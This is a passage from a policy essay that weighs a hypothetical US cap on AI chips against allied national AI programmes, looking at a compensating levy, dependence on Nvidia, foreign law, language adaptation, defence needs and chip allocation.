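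If the losses totalled only 20 trillion won, the users' gain would cover them. The government would still have to collect the money from many thousands of organisations, some of which would deny gaining anything, and pay it to a few companies and regions.

South Korea's proposed fund would use taxes from the chip boom to help young people, regional economies, new industries and education, according to Yi (2026) in *Lee pitches future-oriented fund as he seeks parliamentary support for record-high budget*. President Lee told parliament that the boom's gains were concentrated in certain regions, classes and a small number of companies. The fund would give Seoul a way to share the industry's profits. But a tight cap would shrink those profits just when chip workers needed help, so the government could not rely on the same taxes to compensate them.

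A levy on the capped chips would be a better source. In the earlier invented example, with a cap of 6 million AI chips a year, a charge of $2,000 a chip would raise $12 billion a year. The charge would be a little over 6 percent of the 2025 price of an H100, which was about $31,000. American companies buy most of the chips, so they would pay most of the levy, and the partners could divide the money according to their losses. The levy would also raise the cost of the computing promised to allies, unless their share was exempt.

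Government payments to Samsung or TSMC for idle production lines would protect shareholders and keep the lines ready to restart, but would do little for a construction worker whose project never began or a small supplier with one customer. A government that wanted the exchange to survive an election would need to fund wages, retraining and other investment in the affected regions, starting before the cap took effect.

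### Cost, speed and existing dependence

The best reason for a partner to accept is that its own programme is unlikely to reach the frontier. If companies matched South Korea's state investment, its frontier project would have about $7 billion. Leicht estimated that a serious rival to the American developers would need roughly $500 billion. South Korea may add money later, but its 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs are, by number, about a third of 1 percent of the 3 million older chips in Leicht's plan.

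The speed of AI progress is a related problem. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, told Lee that next year's frontier will differ from this year's, so the government needs to say what it is aiming for. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expected companies and public bodies to abandon the national foundation model once there was a Korean frontier model. By the same reasoning, many would choose a better American model if they trusted the supply.

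The partners would also give up less independence than their programmes appear to provide. South Korea's frontier project, Noetra and Nano 4 all depend on Nvidia chips, and the US government can restrict further deliveries. Taiwan's national computing centre buys some machines from AMD to avoid relying on one supplier, but AMD is also American. The partners currently have no promise of supply, so a written guarantee could improve their position.

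A partner would keep the models it had already trained. The Korean cybersecurity model may be weaker than Mythos, but the US government could not cut off access to it with a letter. A partner that accepts American chips can still have good reasons not to depend on American models for everything.

### Law, language and defence

Three of the main objections depend partly on how the United States would deliver access. Lin's worry about foreign law would be much smaller if a Taiwanese operator ran a copy of the model in Taiwan. A local copy could also be adapted to traditional Chinese or to Japanese factory work. A hosted service would allow neither, so these partners would probably ask for the model's weights, which Washington would be most reluctant to hand over.

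Local adaptation would only partly change an American model's viewpoint. Engineers can train the model further on Taiwanese texts, but they may not find every assumption it learned earlier. Through TAIDE, its national project, Taiwan has a model to compare with the American one and people who know how to look for these assumptions. It would lose both if it closed the project.

The exchange is harder to accept for defence, because a ministry may not want a foreign company to see its questions, even one from an allied country. It may also need the model during a dispute in which its interests differ from America's, which is when Washington would have most reason to restrict access. A promise of access is therefore unlikely to persuade Taiwan to drop its plans for defence models or South Korea to drop its plans for cyber defence.

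The EU's objection concerns who makes the rules. Suppose an American developer decided that its newest model could not comply with EU law. The EU could wait or buy from European frontier developers if it still had them, but if it had given them up, it would have to change the law or do without the model. A guarantee could require American companies to offer a compliant version, but they would probably resist a foreign legislature telling them what to build.

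*What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin policy institute GPPi, describes the same choice for Europe, which can support its own suppliers, at higher cost and for now with weaker AI, or get the best American technology and become more vulnerable to coercion. It also warns that Washington could make access to restricted models conditional on buying American products at every other layer. A partner that accepted such terms would lose its freedom to choose other suppliers at those layers, as well as its frontier programme.

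The American exports programme already contains a possible compromise. It can let a "national champion enterprise" be the main supplier of models or hardware in its home country, in an otherwise mostly American package. Mistral could provide the models for a package sold in France, for example. Partners would have no right to this arrangement, because the Commerce Department decides each case at its own discretion. But the arrangement would let a partner keep a developer, its engineers and some control over language and data.

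Keeping the present programmes would use few chips. South Korea plans 10,000 GPUs, Taiwan expects about 10,000 from private centres, and 27,500 are expected for Noetra. The total of 47,500 is about 0.8 percent of a year's output under the hypothetical cap of 6 million. Replacement chips and the EU's gigafactories would raise the figure, but governments could probably still reserve enough chips for specialised national models without making the cap much less effective. It would be harder to agree on whether South Korea could use its share to train a frontier model.
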